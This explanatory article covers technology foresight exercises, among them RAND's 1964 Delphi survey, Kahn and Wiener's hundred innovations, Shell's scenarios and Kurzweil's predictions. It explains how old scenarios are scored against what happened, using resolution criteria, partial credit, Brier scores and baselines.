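# How past technology foresight scenarios compare with what happened

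## What is a technology foresight exercise, and can a scenario be right or wrong?

Technology foresight is the organised study of what future technology may look like and how it may affect economies and daily life. A foresight exercise is a single study of this kind, and governments or companies usually commission it. The result can be a list of inventions, a table of dates from experts, or a scenario, which is a connected account of how a future might look or come about. The horizon, the number of years between a forecast and the date it is about, is longer than in ordinary business planning, commonly ten to thirty years and sometimes up to fifty.

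Many of those dates have now passed, so anyone can compare the old texts with what happened. Whether the comparison is fair depends on each exercise's purpose, and those purposes differed a good deal.

The field grew out of American military planning after the Second World War. New weapons took so long to develop that planners had to judge what an enemy might be capable of decades later. The US Air Force responded in part by creating RAND, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?* recounts. RAND's staff developed scenarios, expert surveys and simulations in the 1950s.

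Other governments took up foresight for different reasons. Van der Duin (2006) reviews a 1977 study in which the Dutch government's scientific council surveyed the next twenty-five years. Japan was the first country to run regular national surveys of experts, according to Cuhls, Dönitz and colleagues (2024), in *Foresight*. Germany, Britain, France and South Korea adopted its approach in the 1990s. By then the purpose was mostly civilian, and ministries wanted to know which areas of research would bring the largest economic and social returns.

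### The main forms

The simplest form of technology foresight exercise is a list of expected innovations. The best-known example is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that collects work from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn co-founded. It lists one hundred technical innovations in a line or two each, including direct broadcasting from satellites to home receivers and human hibernation for hours or days. Readers learn what to expect and roughly by when, but very little about why.

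A Delphi survey produces something similar through a more elaborate process. The organisers send a panel of experts a series of questionnaires, keep the experts' answers anonymous, and report the group's answers back to them between rounds. Theodore Gordon, who helped run the first published Delphi survey, explains the reasoning in *The Delphi Method*. In a conference room, the loudest person may prevail over the one with the soundest argument, and people dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in front of their peers. An earlier RAND project had tried to combine the tips of horse-racing handicappers. The researchers could check those forecasts within a day, but long-range forecasts can't be checked so quickly.

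For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Nearly half of the 82 worked at RAND. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons, and each received four questionnaires about two months apart.

In round one, the organisers asked the panel on scientific breakthroughs, for example, which inventions were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. They reduced the answers to 49 items. In round two, each panellist estimated how likely each item was to happen in each of a series of time intervals. From these estimates, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which that panellist gave the item an even chance of happening. The median of those years served as the group's estimate, and the quartiles, which mark off the middle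 half of the answers, showed how far the panellists disagreed. In round three, the organisers announced a rough consensus on ten items and invited objections. They also sent back 17 of the unsettled items, some reworded, and asked panellists with outlying views for their reasons. In round four, they shared those reasons with everyone and asked for another estimate.

For the item on widespread use of drugs to change personality, the median year was 2050 after round two, 2000 after round three and 1983 after round four, although the panel had by then read a minority's argument that the research had barely begun and that public hostility would cause delays. A shift of 67 years within a few months does not look like the result of experts learning something about drugs. Gordon and Helmer reported that they had reworded the item and that the panel's membership had changed, and they called the reason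 for the shifting medians uncertain.

Ten years later, in *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) judged the conventional Delphi method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. RAND noted that corporate, government and academic sponsors had by then published hundreds of Delphi studies. Cuhls and colleagues report that most countries then stopped using the method, with Japan the exception.

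Some exercises start instead from a future that the sponsor wants. Helmer (1977), in *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, called this the "normative" mode of planning, in which the planner picks a preferred end and then looks for the means. In 1999 the European Commission's advisers on information technology set out such an end, which they called ambient intelligence, meaning computing that is built into everyday surroundings and responds to the people in them. A group of 35 experts then helped turn the idea into four short stories about ordinary life in 2010, which Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues (2001) compiled in *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010*. In one, a business traveller called Maria walks through immigration without stopping because a device on her wrist handles the identity checks. All four stories describe the same future, and Ducatel and colleagues call them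 complementary and say that they do not offer clearly distinct alternatives.

A set of alternative scenarios describes several futures that cannot all happen, without picking one. Royal Dutch Shell made the form famous. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) recounts that in 1965 the oil company introduced a computerised planning system that looked six years ahead and got a lot wrong even within that period. That same year Shell assigned one employee to think about the longer term, and by 1971 a small team was sending senior executives alternative scenarios for the price of oil. The team issued six scenarios in January 1973. In "Crisis Scenario", the response to an energy shortage came late, prices spiralled and producer governments nationalised the industry. In "Dirigiste Solution", the governments of consuming countries stepped in with subsidies and limits on consumption.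 Shell later cut its sets to three scenarios and then, from 1989, to two, because managers who saw three tended to treat the middle one as the best guess.

Shell's scenario programme had purposes beyond planning. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of the programme, links it to the company's fear of regulation and of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. It also notes that the first scenarios reached British and American policymakers as a warning about OPEC.

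### The objection that scenarios are not predictions

Foresight writers often say in advance that their work is not a prediction to be judged right or wrong. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Kahn and Wiener's statement that their book was not "an attempt to 'predict' any particular aspect of the future". Ducatel and colleagues wrote that the European scenarios "describe plausible futures, but are not predictions". Shell's planners held the same view of their own scenarios. The opening page of Gordon and Helmer's study distinguishes "forecasting", the mapping of possible futures, from "predicting" a single one.

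If that is right, someone who marks a scenario against events has misunderstood what it is for. Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, argued at a workshop whose proceedings appear in the National Academies' *Lessons from Experience* that the test of a scenario is whether it leads people to act better now. In the 1980s an oil company asked him whether there was a scenario in which the Cold War ended. He concluded that there was, and the company changed its behaviour. In the Institute for the Future's *Foresight Forensics*, a practitioner admits that one of his early scenarios was wrong about everything and argues that the goal is to be "usefully wrong".

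This objection is partly right. At most one of a set of rival scenarios can match the outcome, so it would be a mistake to count the others as failed forecasts. A scenario can also still have value if it gets a detail wrong, such as which device a character owns.

But a report that disclaims prediction in its preface can still make claims about the future in its text. Ducatel and colleagues deny making predictions, yet on the same page they propose dates, around 2010, for technologies and products to reach the market. Kahn and Wiener labelled their hundred innovations "very likely" before the end of the century and added that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind them. That may not be prediction in a strict sense, but it states how likely something is by a certain date, and a reader in 2001 could check it.

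Scenarios also contain assumptions about how technology spreads, and these can be wrong even if every device in the scenarios exists. Ducatel and colleagues expected ambient intelligence to come from the convergence of three technologies, with industrial uses leading. They thought Maria's world could arrive relatively early because it extended existing approaches in fairly small steps. They placed another story, about shared cars and city-wide traffic control, further off, mainly because it needed major new infrastructure. That story also assumed that the public would accept shared rides and traffic management.

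Calling a scenario plausible or implausible makes a claim about the future, though a weak one. Shell's planners avoided attaching probabilities to their scenarios, yet in 1973 they judged the business-as-usual outlook implausible, a judgment that events could have proved wrong. They were vindicated within months, when an oil embargo set off a world energy crisis, and Shell's scenario work became famous largely for this reason. Pierre Wack, one of the team's leaders, later claimed that the 1972 scenarios had allowed Shell to foresee the price rise. *Ghost in a Shell* treats his claim as the start of a myth. Whether or not he was right, practitioners cannot take credit for such a success and then say that scenarios are not predictions when one fails.

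Helmer's defence of forecasting has the same feature. By 1977 he was using "forecast" for a statement with a probability attached and "prediction" for one without, and he argued that people should judge forecasts by their usefulness to planners. He then cited an earlier survey of Delphi results, which had found that, of the events experts had given a 60 per cent chance of happening by the time of the survey, about 60 per cent had happened. This is a good test of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often forecasts come true, but it requires checking whether the forecast events happened.

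Finally, sponsors acted on these texts. Gordon and Helmer justified their study by pointing out that beliefs about the next fifty years already shaped spending on weapons, schools and cities. The European scenarios had the more direct purpose of focusing discussion on what research the European Union should fund under the Sixth Framework Programme, its next multi-year research budget. Ambient intelligence had already entered the work programmes for 2000 and 2001. People who use scenarios of 2010 to guide public spending should give the public some account of how those scenarios compared with what happened.

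### What there is to judge

Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller observe that the field has no agreed criteria for assessing its studies. Hulme and Dessai (2008) offer a useful start in *Predicting, deciding, learning*. Using the British climate scenarios of 1991 to 2002 as their example, they asked separately whether the future turned out as envisaged, whether good decisions followed, and whether people learned anything. For technology scenarios, it is useful to split the first question into three parts, which are single statements, timing, and the coverage of a set of scenarios. Together with the effect on decisions, this gives four things to judge.

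A forecast statement is a single checkable claim from a scenario, survey or book. A marker can judge whether it came true at all and, separately, whether it came true on time. The two questions are easy to confuse. When Gordon looked back at the 1964 survey, he counted "more reliable weather forecasts" among the successes and a manned landing on Mars among the big misses, without giving dates for either. The panel's median date for weather forecasts had been 1975, and the original item was "reliable" forecasts, which is a stricter requirement than "more reliable" ones. Markers need rules because small choices like these can turn a miss into a hit.

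A scenario that describes a desired future is also hard to judge because it may be meant to help bring that future about. Gordon and Helmer noted the objection that long-range forecasts may fulfil or defeat themselves. The European advisers hoped their scenarios would help fulfil themselves, and the preface calls scenario planning "a tool to help us invent our future". If part of that future failed to arrive, someone scoring the scenarios can record the failure but cannot tell from the text alone whether the advisers misjudged the technology or Europe made too little effort.

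The fairest test of a set of alternative scenarios is whether it covered what happened. *Energy scenario choices*, by Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues, applies this test to twelve British energy exercises from 1978 to 2002. It also examines whether each set was built around the uncertainties that turned out to matter, but does not score accuracy. The oldest of the twelve, a 1978 government paper, contained a single forecast but described it as covering "a wide range of possible futures".

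Even a large set of scenarios may miss what happens. The Tyndall Centre, a British climate research centre, reviewed more than 80 scenarios from 2000 to 2009 and reports that only one explored a fall in the country's energy demand to the level that occurred (*UK energy experts call for wider range of plausible futures*, 2026). Many energy scenarios had coal plants with carbon capture operating at scale by 2022, but Britain no longer generates electricity from coal and never used carbon capture in its electricity system. A set of scenarios can also be too wide. If it includes every possible outcome, it will cover whatever happens but be of no use to a planner. Judging a set's coverage therefore also means considering how much it ruled out.

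The remaining test is a scenario's effect on decisions, which Schwartz thought the only proper test. It is by far the hardest to apply, because someone has to establish what the organisation would have done without the exercise. For the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a RAND team reviewed 52 studies that evaluated scenario work and found little compelling evidence for the large benefits that advocates often claim. The team identified only one empirical study of organisational performance, which found that scenario use was correlated with higher profits and returns on capital in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting. The correlation is encouraging, but it could also arise because prosperous firms have more money to spend on scenarios.

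Most published scoring covers single statements and their timing, largely because these are easier to check than decisions. A scorer needs only the old text, a rule for deciding what counts as true, and a record of what happened. Studying decisions requires access to the people who made them, often decades after they have left.

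## How is an old scenario turned into statements that can be marked?

To mark an old scenario against events, the marker has to extract the claims, reword the unclear ones, decide what would count as true, choose judges, collect their marks, settle disagreements, and then look for important developments that the scenario left out. A different choice at almost any of these steps changes the final percentage, sometimes by a lot.

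### Extracting and rewording the claims

The marker first splits the prose into separate forecast statements, and has to decide where each one ends. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer who helped to mark the book for Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) received this as two statements, and marked the first false and the second true. As a single statement it would be false. Splitting it gives Kurzweil one correct statement out of two, although the correct one predicts only that local roads would stay mostly conventional.

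There is no natural way to count the predictions in a scenario. John Rennie reports in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) that Kurzweil counted 108 early that year. By October, Kurzweil's *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) put the number at 147, and Armstrong worked with 172.

Cutting a scenario into separate statements can also remove the context a statement needs to make sense. One statement from Kurzweil's chapter on 2019 began "The issue is complicated by" and then described the growing share of working time that employees spend learning. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, a call for volunteer markers, had to ask what Kurzweil was talking about.

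Some claims are too vague to mark. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study for the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes one way of handling them. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents. They excluded eight that made causal claims or used words like "perhaps", and wrote a standard lexicon so that every analyst would read other loose terms the same way. They could verify only 435 of the remaining 761 forecasts, partly for lack of time and partly for lack of good evidence.

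A gap of that size leaves the overall rate uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 435 came true. The rate for all 761 could then be anywhere between 29 and 71 per cent, depending on how many of the rest came true.

The statements dropped for being vague probably also differ in subject from the ones that are kept. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives six examples of old forecasts precise enough to mark. Five of them concern regularly measured quantities, such as world population or the fuel efficiency of cars. Its examples of vague forecasts include general immunisation against disease, "high-IQ machines" and reliable weather forecasts. If these examples are typical, dropping vague claims leaves a sample with more steady trends and fewer inventions.

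Hedges cause a different problem. An invented example is "household robots may be common by 2000". A marker who excludes the statement records nothing, and one who deletes the "may" records a miss. A marker who keeps the wording can never mark it false, because "may" allows either outcome. Muehlhauser points out that people use words such as "possibly" and "likely" for very different degrees of confidence, so there is no safe way to turn them into numbers afterwards. It is probably fairest to group hedged statements separately and report the result with and without them.

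### Deciding what counts as true

The next step is to fix a resolution criterion, the rule for deciding whether a statement came true. For technology, the main question is whether something has to exist or be in wide use. Mullins gives the example of flying cars. She counts a forecast that they would exist by 2010 as realised, because developers had built some by then. A forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 failed, and they are still not commonplace today.

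Old scenarios often don't make clear what stage a technology is supposed to reach. "Will be available" could mean a laboratory prototype, an expensive product or something in most homes. More predictions will count as correct if a prototype is enough than if wide use is required, so a marker should choose the standard before looking up what happened.

A forecast should earn no credit for a criterion that was already met when it was written, unless it predicted that things would stay the same. Rennie raises this objection to a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said computers would "disappear" by 2010. Kurzweil would defend the claim by saying that their functions had moved into phones and other small devices. But smartphones and pocket computers were already popular commercial products in 2005, so on that reading the claim was already true when he made it.

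Marking also requires a rule for how far off a date can be. Mullins allowed an error of 30 per cent of the horizon in either direction, and other studies have been stricter or looser. Her team also needed rules for less obvious cases. If the forecast was for the world economy to grow by 3.5 per cent a year from 1990 to 2000, they checked it at the end of the period instead of at the midpoint.

Markers who give partial credit must choose how to calculate it. Mullins cites a forecast that solar cells would reach 40 per cent efficiency by 2005, when they reached only 36. The forecast scores 0 if it is marked as simply true or false, and 0.9 if the marker divides 36 by 40. If efficiency was 30 per cent when the forecast was made (a figure assumed here for the arithmetic), it rose by six of the ten percentage points expected, which suggests a score of 0.6. This last method is usually the fairest,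 since the forecaster deserves no credit for progress that had already happened.

### The central data store of 1964

How a forecast is marked can depend on the meaning of two words. In the 1964 RAND survey, Gordon and Helmer asked their panel about a central data storage facility "with wide access for general or specialized information retrieval". As Muehlhauser quotes it, the forecast was that this would be in use between 1971 and 1991. He notes that the date it came into use differs by decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

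Rennie's article includes figures for the relevant years on the internet, American online services such as CompuServe, and the French Minitel network, whose terminals the state gave to telephone subscribers.

| Meaning of "wide access" | Evidence | Mark for 1971–1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of users | About 750,000 customers of American online services in 1987 | Hit |
| Millions of users | Almost 3 million Minitel terminals in 1987; about 2 million people with internet access in 1990 | Hit, but a miss if only American services count |
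| Billions of users | About 2 million people with internet access in 1990 and 124 million in 2000 | Miss |

The word "central" is also hard to mark. The internet has no central store, and about 40 separate services shared the 750,000 American customers, an average of fewer than 19,000 each. A marker who insists on a single facility can still count "thousands of users" as correct, but would find it much harder to justify "millions".

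The dates have also changed meaning. They look like the quartiles of the panel's answers. If so, a quarter of the panellists expected the facility only after 1991, and "between 1971 and 1991" makes the panel sound more certain than it was.

Muehlhauser accepts that a vague forecast can be marked if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. The world had little more than three billion people in 1964, so the panel can hardly have meant billions of users. Both of the remaining readings give a hit, at least if Minitel or the internet counts as a central store. "Hit" is therefore the better mark, but it depends on a lot of interpretation, which the marker should record beside it. Mullins's team recorded how much interpretation every forecast needed, on a five-point scale from "all interpretation" to "no interpretation".

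### Choosing judges and settling disagreements

The easiest approach is to have forecasters mark their own statements. They know what they meant, but they also have the most to gain from a good result. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, the futurist Andy Hines marked his group's forecasts for 2025 and found 66 per cent correct and 22 per cent "essentially correct". The total of 88 per cent is close to the score Kurzweil gave himself.

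Self-marking also happens in organisations that take accuracy seriously. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) examined the forecasts that Open Philanthropy's staff attach to their grants. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that whoever made a forecast typically also scores it, and that the scored forecasts are not a random sample.

Outside judges have no such stake, but they differ from one another. Armstrong asked volunteers to mark Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from "true" through "cannot decide" to "false". Among the nine who answered his own appeal, 42 per cent of the marks were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 per cent "false" or "weakly false". A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, gave 30 and 57 per cent for the same book on the same scale. The score also depends on how the marks are counted. Leaving out the "cannot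 decide" marks would raise the first group's share of "true" or "weakly true" from 42 to 48 per cent.

Mullins handled disagreement by review. One researcher looked for two independent sources for each forecast, although about 15 per cent of the verified forecasts had only one. A senior analyst then checked the work, and the team consulted outside experts if sources conflicted. Other people can therefore inspect the reason for each verdict. Averaging volunteers' marks doesn't provide such reasons, though it does show how much the judges disagreed.

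Averages can also mislead, depending on what is averaged. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported a follow-up in which 34 volunteers marked 105 statements about that year. About 12 per cent of all their marks were "true" and roughly half were "false", but this does not mean that 12 per cent of the predictions came true. If the marks for each statement are averaged and rounded to the nearest point on the scale, only 3 of the 105 statements come out as true and 32 as false. A statement's average can reach either end of the scale only if nearly all the volunteers agree, so this method moves many statements towards the middle.

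### Looking for omissions

A hit rate covers only the statements in the old text, so a foresight exercise could get every one of them right and still miss the most important change of its period.

Jamais Cascio, in the Institute for the Future's *Foresight Forensics*, recommends that foresight writers reread their old forecasts and ask what was missing as well as what was wrong. When he tried this on a forecast from 2010, he found that he had assumed governments would be willing to act on climate change by 2020, and that the same optimism recurred in his other work. He says much less about omissions than about errors, perhaps because nothing in an old text prompts the reader to notice what it left out.

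A more reliable method is to list the period's important developments first, ideally with people who haven't read the scenario, and then search the text for each one. Kurzweil wrote in a 2010 essay that a few years earlier people did not use social networks, wikis or blogs, and those three could start such a list for his own book. The result still depends on who decides what was important, so a review should report omissions alongside the hit rate rather than count them in it.

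### From marks to a score

The simplest score is the hit rate, the percentage of marked statements that came true.

Calibration, unlike a hit rate, reflects how confident the forecaster was. The survey that Helmer cited checked it for events given a 60 per cent chance, and a fuller test also checks other levels of confidence. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and tell us nothing. Muehlhauser's example is someone who gives a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads.

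The Brier score puts confidence and outcome into one number. For N forecasts it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Imagine two forecasters who each see half of their predicted events happen. One said 90 per cent every time and scores 0.41. The other said 50 per cent every time and scores 0.25. Their hit rates are identical, but the first was badly overconfident.

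Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so stating q gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

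These numbers measure skill only when compared with a baseline, which is the result a simple alternative method would have produced. Anybody can reach a high hit rate by predicting that the population will grow and that local roads will look much the same. If a forecaster gets 80 statements out of 100 right, and extending existing trends would also have got 80 right, the forecaster has shown no extra skill. A hit rate of 30 per cent could be impressive if nearly everyone at the time thought the predictions absurd.

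A marker can sometimes calculate how often guesses would be right. The political scientist Philip Tetlock gave his experts questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, so a random guess would be right one time in three. Statements taken from a scenario rarely have fixed alternatives. Armstrong wrote that even 30 per cent correct was much better than chance for Kurzweil's predictions. When readers asked how he had calculated the chance rate, he replied that it was a subjective impression and that the predictions were too varied to establish a base rate. One reader remembered noting in the margins which predictions he agreed with when he read the book at high school. If he could find his copy, those notes would be a better baseline than anything else available, because he made them before anyone knew the answers.

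### Muehlhauser's seven obstacles

Muehlhauser set out to learn how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead tend to be, and whether a grantmaker should rely on them. His main finding was that he could learn little from past exercises, for seven reasons.

1. Many forecasts are too imprecise to judge. A 1964 forecast of "general immunization" by 2000 could mean one universal vaccine or wide delivery of several ordinary ones.
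2. Some precise forecasts are hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that Mullins's team found disagreed substantially, and one of them counted people from 15.
3. Forecasters rarely put numbers on their confidence, which rules out calibration and Brier scores.
4. There is usually no baseline, so nobody knows how hard the forecasts were. Muehlhauser was not convinced even by the comparison with random guesses in the study that he had commissioned from Mullins.
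5. Forecasters had unclear or weak reasons to be accurate. Most exercises had no plan to check the results, and few set people or methods to compete on the same questions.
6. Hardly any study can show why some forecasts did better. If trend forecasts beat expert opinion, the reason could be the method, or it could be that people use trends for easier subjects. A randomised trial could separate the two.
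7. Old exercises may differ too much from present ones. Subjects, training and methods have all changed, and Open Philanthropy's staff now know research results that earlier forecasters lacked.

Some of these problems are easier to fix than others. A marker can try several readings of a vague statement, as with the data store, and can often build a trend baseline if the old statistics survive. The forecasters' confidence is much harder to recover. Researchers have proposed inferring probabilities from a forecaster's choice of words, but Muehlhauser wants that method tested more before he relies on it. It is also too late to give the forecasters of 1964 a stronger reason to be accurate.

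Muehlhauser thinks that Tetlock's research comes closest to avoiding these problems. But most of the "long-term" forecasts whose results Tetlock published in 2005 looked only three to five years ahead. The evidence on technology forecasts over twenty or thirty years is therefore weaker than the neat percentages make it seem. It is good enough to reveal large, repeated errors, such as expecting wide use soon after a first prototype, but not to show that one forecaster was slightly better than another.

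### Was Kurzweil right 86 per cent of the time, or 7?

Kurzweil marked 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a year or two. Together these make up 86 per cent. He judged 17 more partly correct and 3 wrong. In 2022 a blogger with a background in software engineering went through Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions and accepted 4 of the 59 that seemed possible to rate, or 7 per cent.

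The two results are for different sets of predictions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis encouraged the impression that they were for the same set by quoting the 86 per cent with reference to the Wikipedia list. Kurzweil's figure covers one book's predictions for 2009. The Wikipedia list contains only some of those, along with predictions for 2019 and others from a book he published in 1990. Part of the gap therefore comes from the difference in predictions rather than from how strictly they were marked.

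Kurzweil predicted computers in sizes ranging from rings, pins and credit cards up to thin books. He marked this "essentially correct", citing book-sized computers and the iPod nano, a music player not much larger than a credit card. The blogger marked a shorter version of the statement false, because the prediction joined the sizes with "and" but only the book-sized computers existed. Under a partial-credit rule, both would have had to give a verdict somewhere in between.

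Kurzweil said he was right about displays that project images into the eye because such displays existed and he had never claimed that they would be common. The blogger rejected a similar prediction about displays in eyeglasses because pilots had used head-mounted displays in 1999, so their existence ten years later was no achievement. The blogger has the better argument, because Kurzweil's reading may fit his words but leaves very little for him to have predicted.

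Kurzweil was less careful about the word "common" elsewhere. He had written that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be "commonly used" in 2009, and he insisted that they were, pointing to image sensors. Rennie called them a niche product. The two men roughly agreed on the facts but disagreed about what "commonly" means. Both cited much the same forecast, that such chips would still make up only about 6 per cent of semiconductor sales outside memory by 2015, or of the whole market in Kurzweil's version.

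Kurzweil also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. When he later marked the prediction, he got close to twelve by counting the processors in a phone, a camera, a headset and the printer on the desk, and added that chips with several cores would soon carry the total past a dozen. Few readers in 1999 would probably have understood the prediction that way. He chose the criterion after he knew the outcome, which a marker should avoid.

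By contrast, his tolerance about dates explains little of the gap between his score and those of Armstrong's two groups of volunteers. Without the 12 late predictions, his score falls only from 86 to 78 per cent. The volunteers marked the same book's predictions for the same year and gave scores of 42 and 30 per cent. Most of the remaining gap must come from how people read the words, how they divided the text, and what they believed about the technology of 2009.

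The volunteers could have been wrong about the technology. One reader of Armstrong's results suggested showing them Kurzweil's evidence for each prediction and counting how many marks changed, which would separate ignorance of the facts from disagreement over wording. Until somebody runs that test, 30 to 42 per cent is a better estimate for the 2009 predictions than either of the famous figures, because the volunteers had less at stake than Kurzweil and marked the right list. The range does, though, include predictions they thought only weakly true.

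## How did the American forecasts of the 1960s for the year 2000 turn out?

Kurzweil made his predictions for 2009 ten years in advance, but two American studies of the 1960s contained forecasts for more than thirty years ahead, to 2000 and in places beyond. They were Gordon and Helmer's survey of experts for RAND and Kahn and Wiener's list of one hundred innovations. A panel of judges has since assessed every item on the list. Gordon and RAND have reviewed the survey only informally, but the original report gives enough dates and figures to check parts of it.

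### RAND's survey of 1964

Gordon recalls that the 82 respondents included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the physicist Dennis Gabor. From the panels' answers, Gordon and Helmer put together short descriptions of the world in 1984, 2000 and 2100. In 1984, surgeons would commonly transplant organs, translating machines would help people communicate across the world, and there would be a permanent base on the Moon. By 2000, people would have landed on Mars, fusion would be a new source of energy, and general immunisation against bacteria and viruses would be available.

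For many items the report also gives the median year and the quartiles:

| Forecast | Median year | Middle half of the answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global system of communication satellites | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Working by 1969 |
| Oral contraceptives or another simple, cheap method | 1970 | 1970–1983 | In wide use by 1970 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No power station by 2000 |
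| Machine scoring above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | No such machine by 2000 |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not achieved by 2000 |
| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Vaccines for particular diseases only |

The two successful forecasts had the shortest horizons, and both technologies were already well under way in 1964. The contraceptive pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960, so the panel was predicting only that it would become cheap and common.

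A median date gives an event only an even chance of having happened, so missing it does not by itself make the forecast bad. But Gordon and Helmer also asked some panels for the year by which they were 90 per cent confident the event would have happened, and this was typically 1.8 times as far away as the median date. For fusion, that ratio implies 90 per cent confidence by about 2004, when no fusion plant was supplying power.

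The IQ item shows how a panel can agree more closely and become less accurate. Gordon and Helmer suspected that the original wording was too vague, so they asked instead about a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. They then explained that "comprehend" meant only being able to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the range shrank to 1984–2000. Gordon and Helmer presented the narrowing as a success for clearer wording, but AI systems that can answer such questions well arrived in the 2020s, within the first range and after the end of the second.

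The automation panel did better on the everyday uses of computers. Its list included direct links between shops and banks for checking credit and recording sales, and automatic searches of legal information, both of which were in use well before 2000. The panel was too optimistic about robots that would collect refuse and work as household servants. Other developments came sooner than forecast. Gordon and Helmer placed the electronic delivery of newspapers to the home in their description of 2100, but people were reading newspapers on the web in the 1990s. The panel's 25 items did not include the personal computer.

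The panel's population forecasts are the easiest to check because they were plain numbers. The panel expected about 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000; the actual figures were roughly 4.8 and 6.1 billion. Gordon and Helmer noticed at the time that these estimates were well below a simple extension of past growth. Growth of 2 per cent a year, about the rate of the early 1960s, would have produced 6.4 billion people by 2000, so the panel's error for that year was about three times that of a crude extrapolation. The panel expected 8 billion people in 2100. Bauman (2020), in RAND's own review, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, noted that the world already had 7.8 billion and judged the forecast to be about 80 years off.

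Bauman's article is otherwise fairly favorable to the survey. It lists artificial organs, oral contraception, automated translators and the loss of some jobs to robots among the predictions that came true. However, it doesn't say when they came true, and the translators were supposed to be in use by 1984, which was before useful translation software reached the general public. The forecast that information would be recorded directly on the human brain had not come true, although Bauman points out that Pentagon researchers had done something like it with mice, which may make the idea seem less strange.

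Gordon's own review, which he called cursory, named thirteen forecasts that were "on target" and five big misses. All thirteen successes come from the science panel's list of 31 items, whose first twenty had median dates no later than 2000. Gordon credited the panel with 13 out of 20, or 65 per cent. This is probably generous, since he ignored whether forecasts came true late. He also left out several of the same twenty items, including mining of the ocean floor and sea farms producing a fifth of the world's food. He mentioned only the landing on Mars from the space panel's long list, although the permanent Moon base had not appeared either.

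### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Kahn had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND before he turned to long-range forecasting. His list with Wiener is easier to assess because it has a fixed number of items and a single deadline, the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had the whole list assessed soon after that deadline.

Albright recruited eight judges with experience in a range of scientific fields, some from industry and some from universities. Muehlhauser describes how they worked. Each judge independently gave every item a mark from 1 to 5:

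1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that had come true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that had come true.
3. "Not Yet": something that might still happen.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight marks and rated an item as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 per cent of the items counted as accurate.

This cut-off has some odd effects. If seven judges gave an item 2 and the eighth gave it 3, the average would be 2.125 and the item would fail, even though seven of the eight thought it had come true. If four judges gave 1 and four gave 3, the average would be exactly 2 and the item would pass, although half the panel thought it had not happened. Whether an item passed therefore depended partly on how impressed the judges were. Muehlhauser notes that averaging ranked categories is technically improper, but he guesses that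 it made little difference to the overall result.

Accuracy varied a great deal by subject. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that those about computers and communication were about 80 per cent correct. The figure was 50 per cent or less in each of the other eight fields: infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, the environment, and lifestyle. Albright attributed the difference to steady improvements and falling costs in computing that were already visible in 1967.

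Because of this difference, the overall hit rate of 45 per cent doesn't describe any part of the list very well. If computing supplied a fifth of the items, for example, the rest would have a hit rate of only 36 per cent. With a hundred items spread over nine fields, each field has about eleven, so the gap between computing and any single field could depend on three or four judgments. The gap between computing and all the other fields combined is harder to attribute to chance. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) suggests a similar pattern in a separate set of forecasts, where those about sensing and processing information tended to be more accurate.

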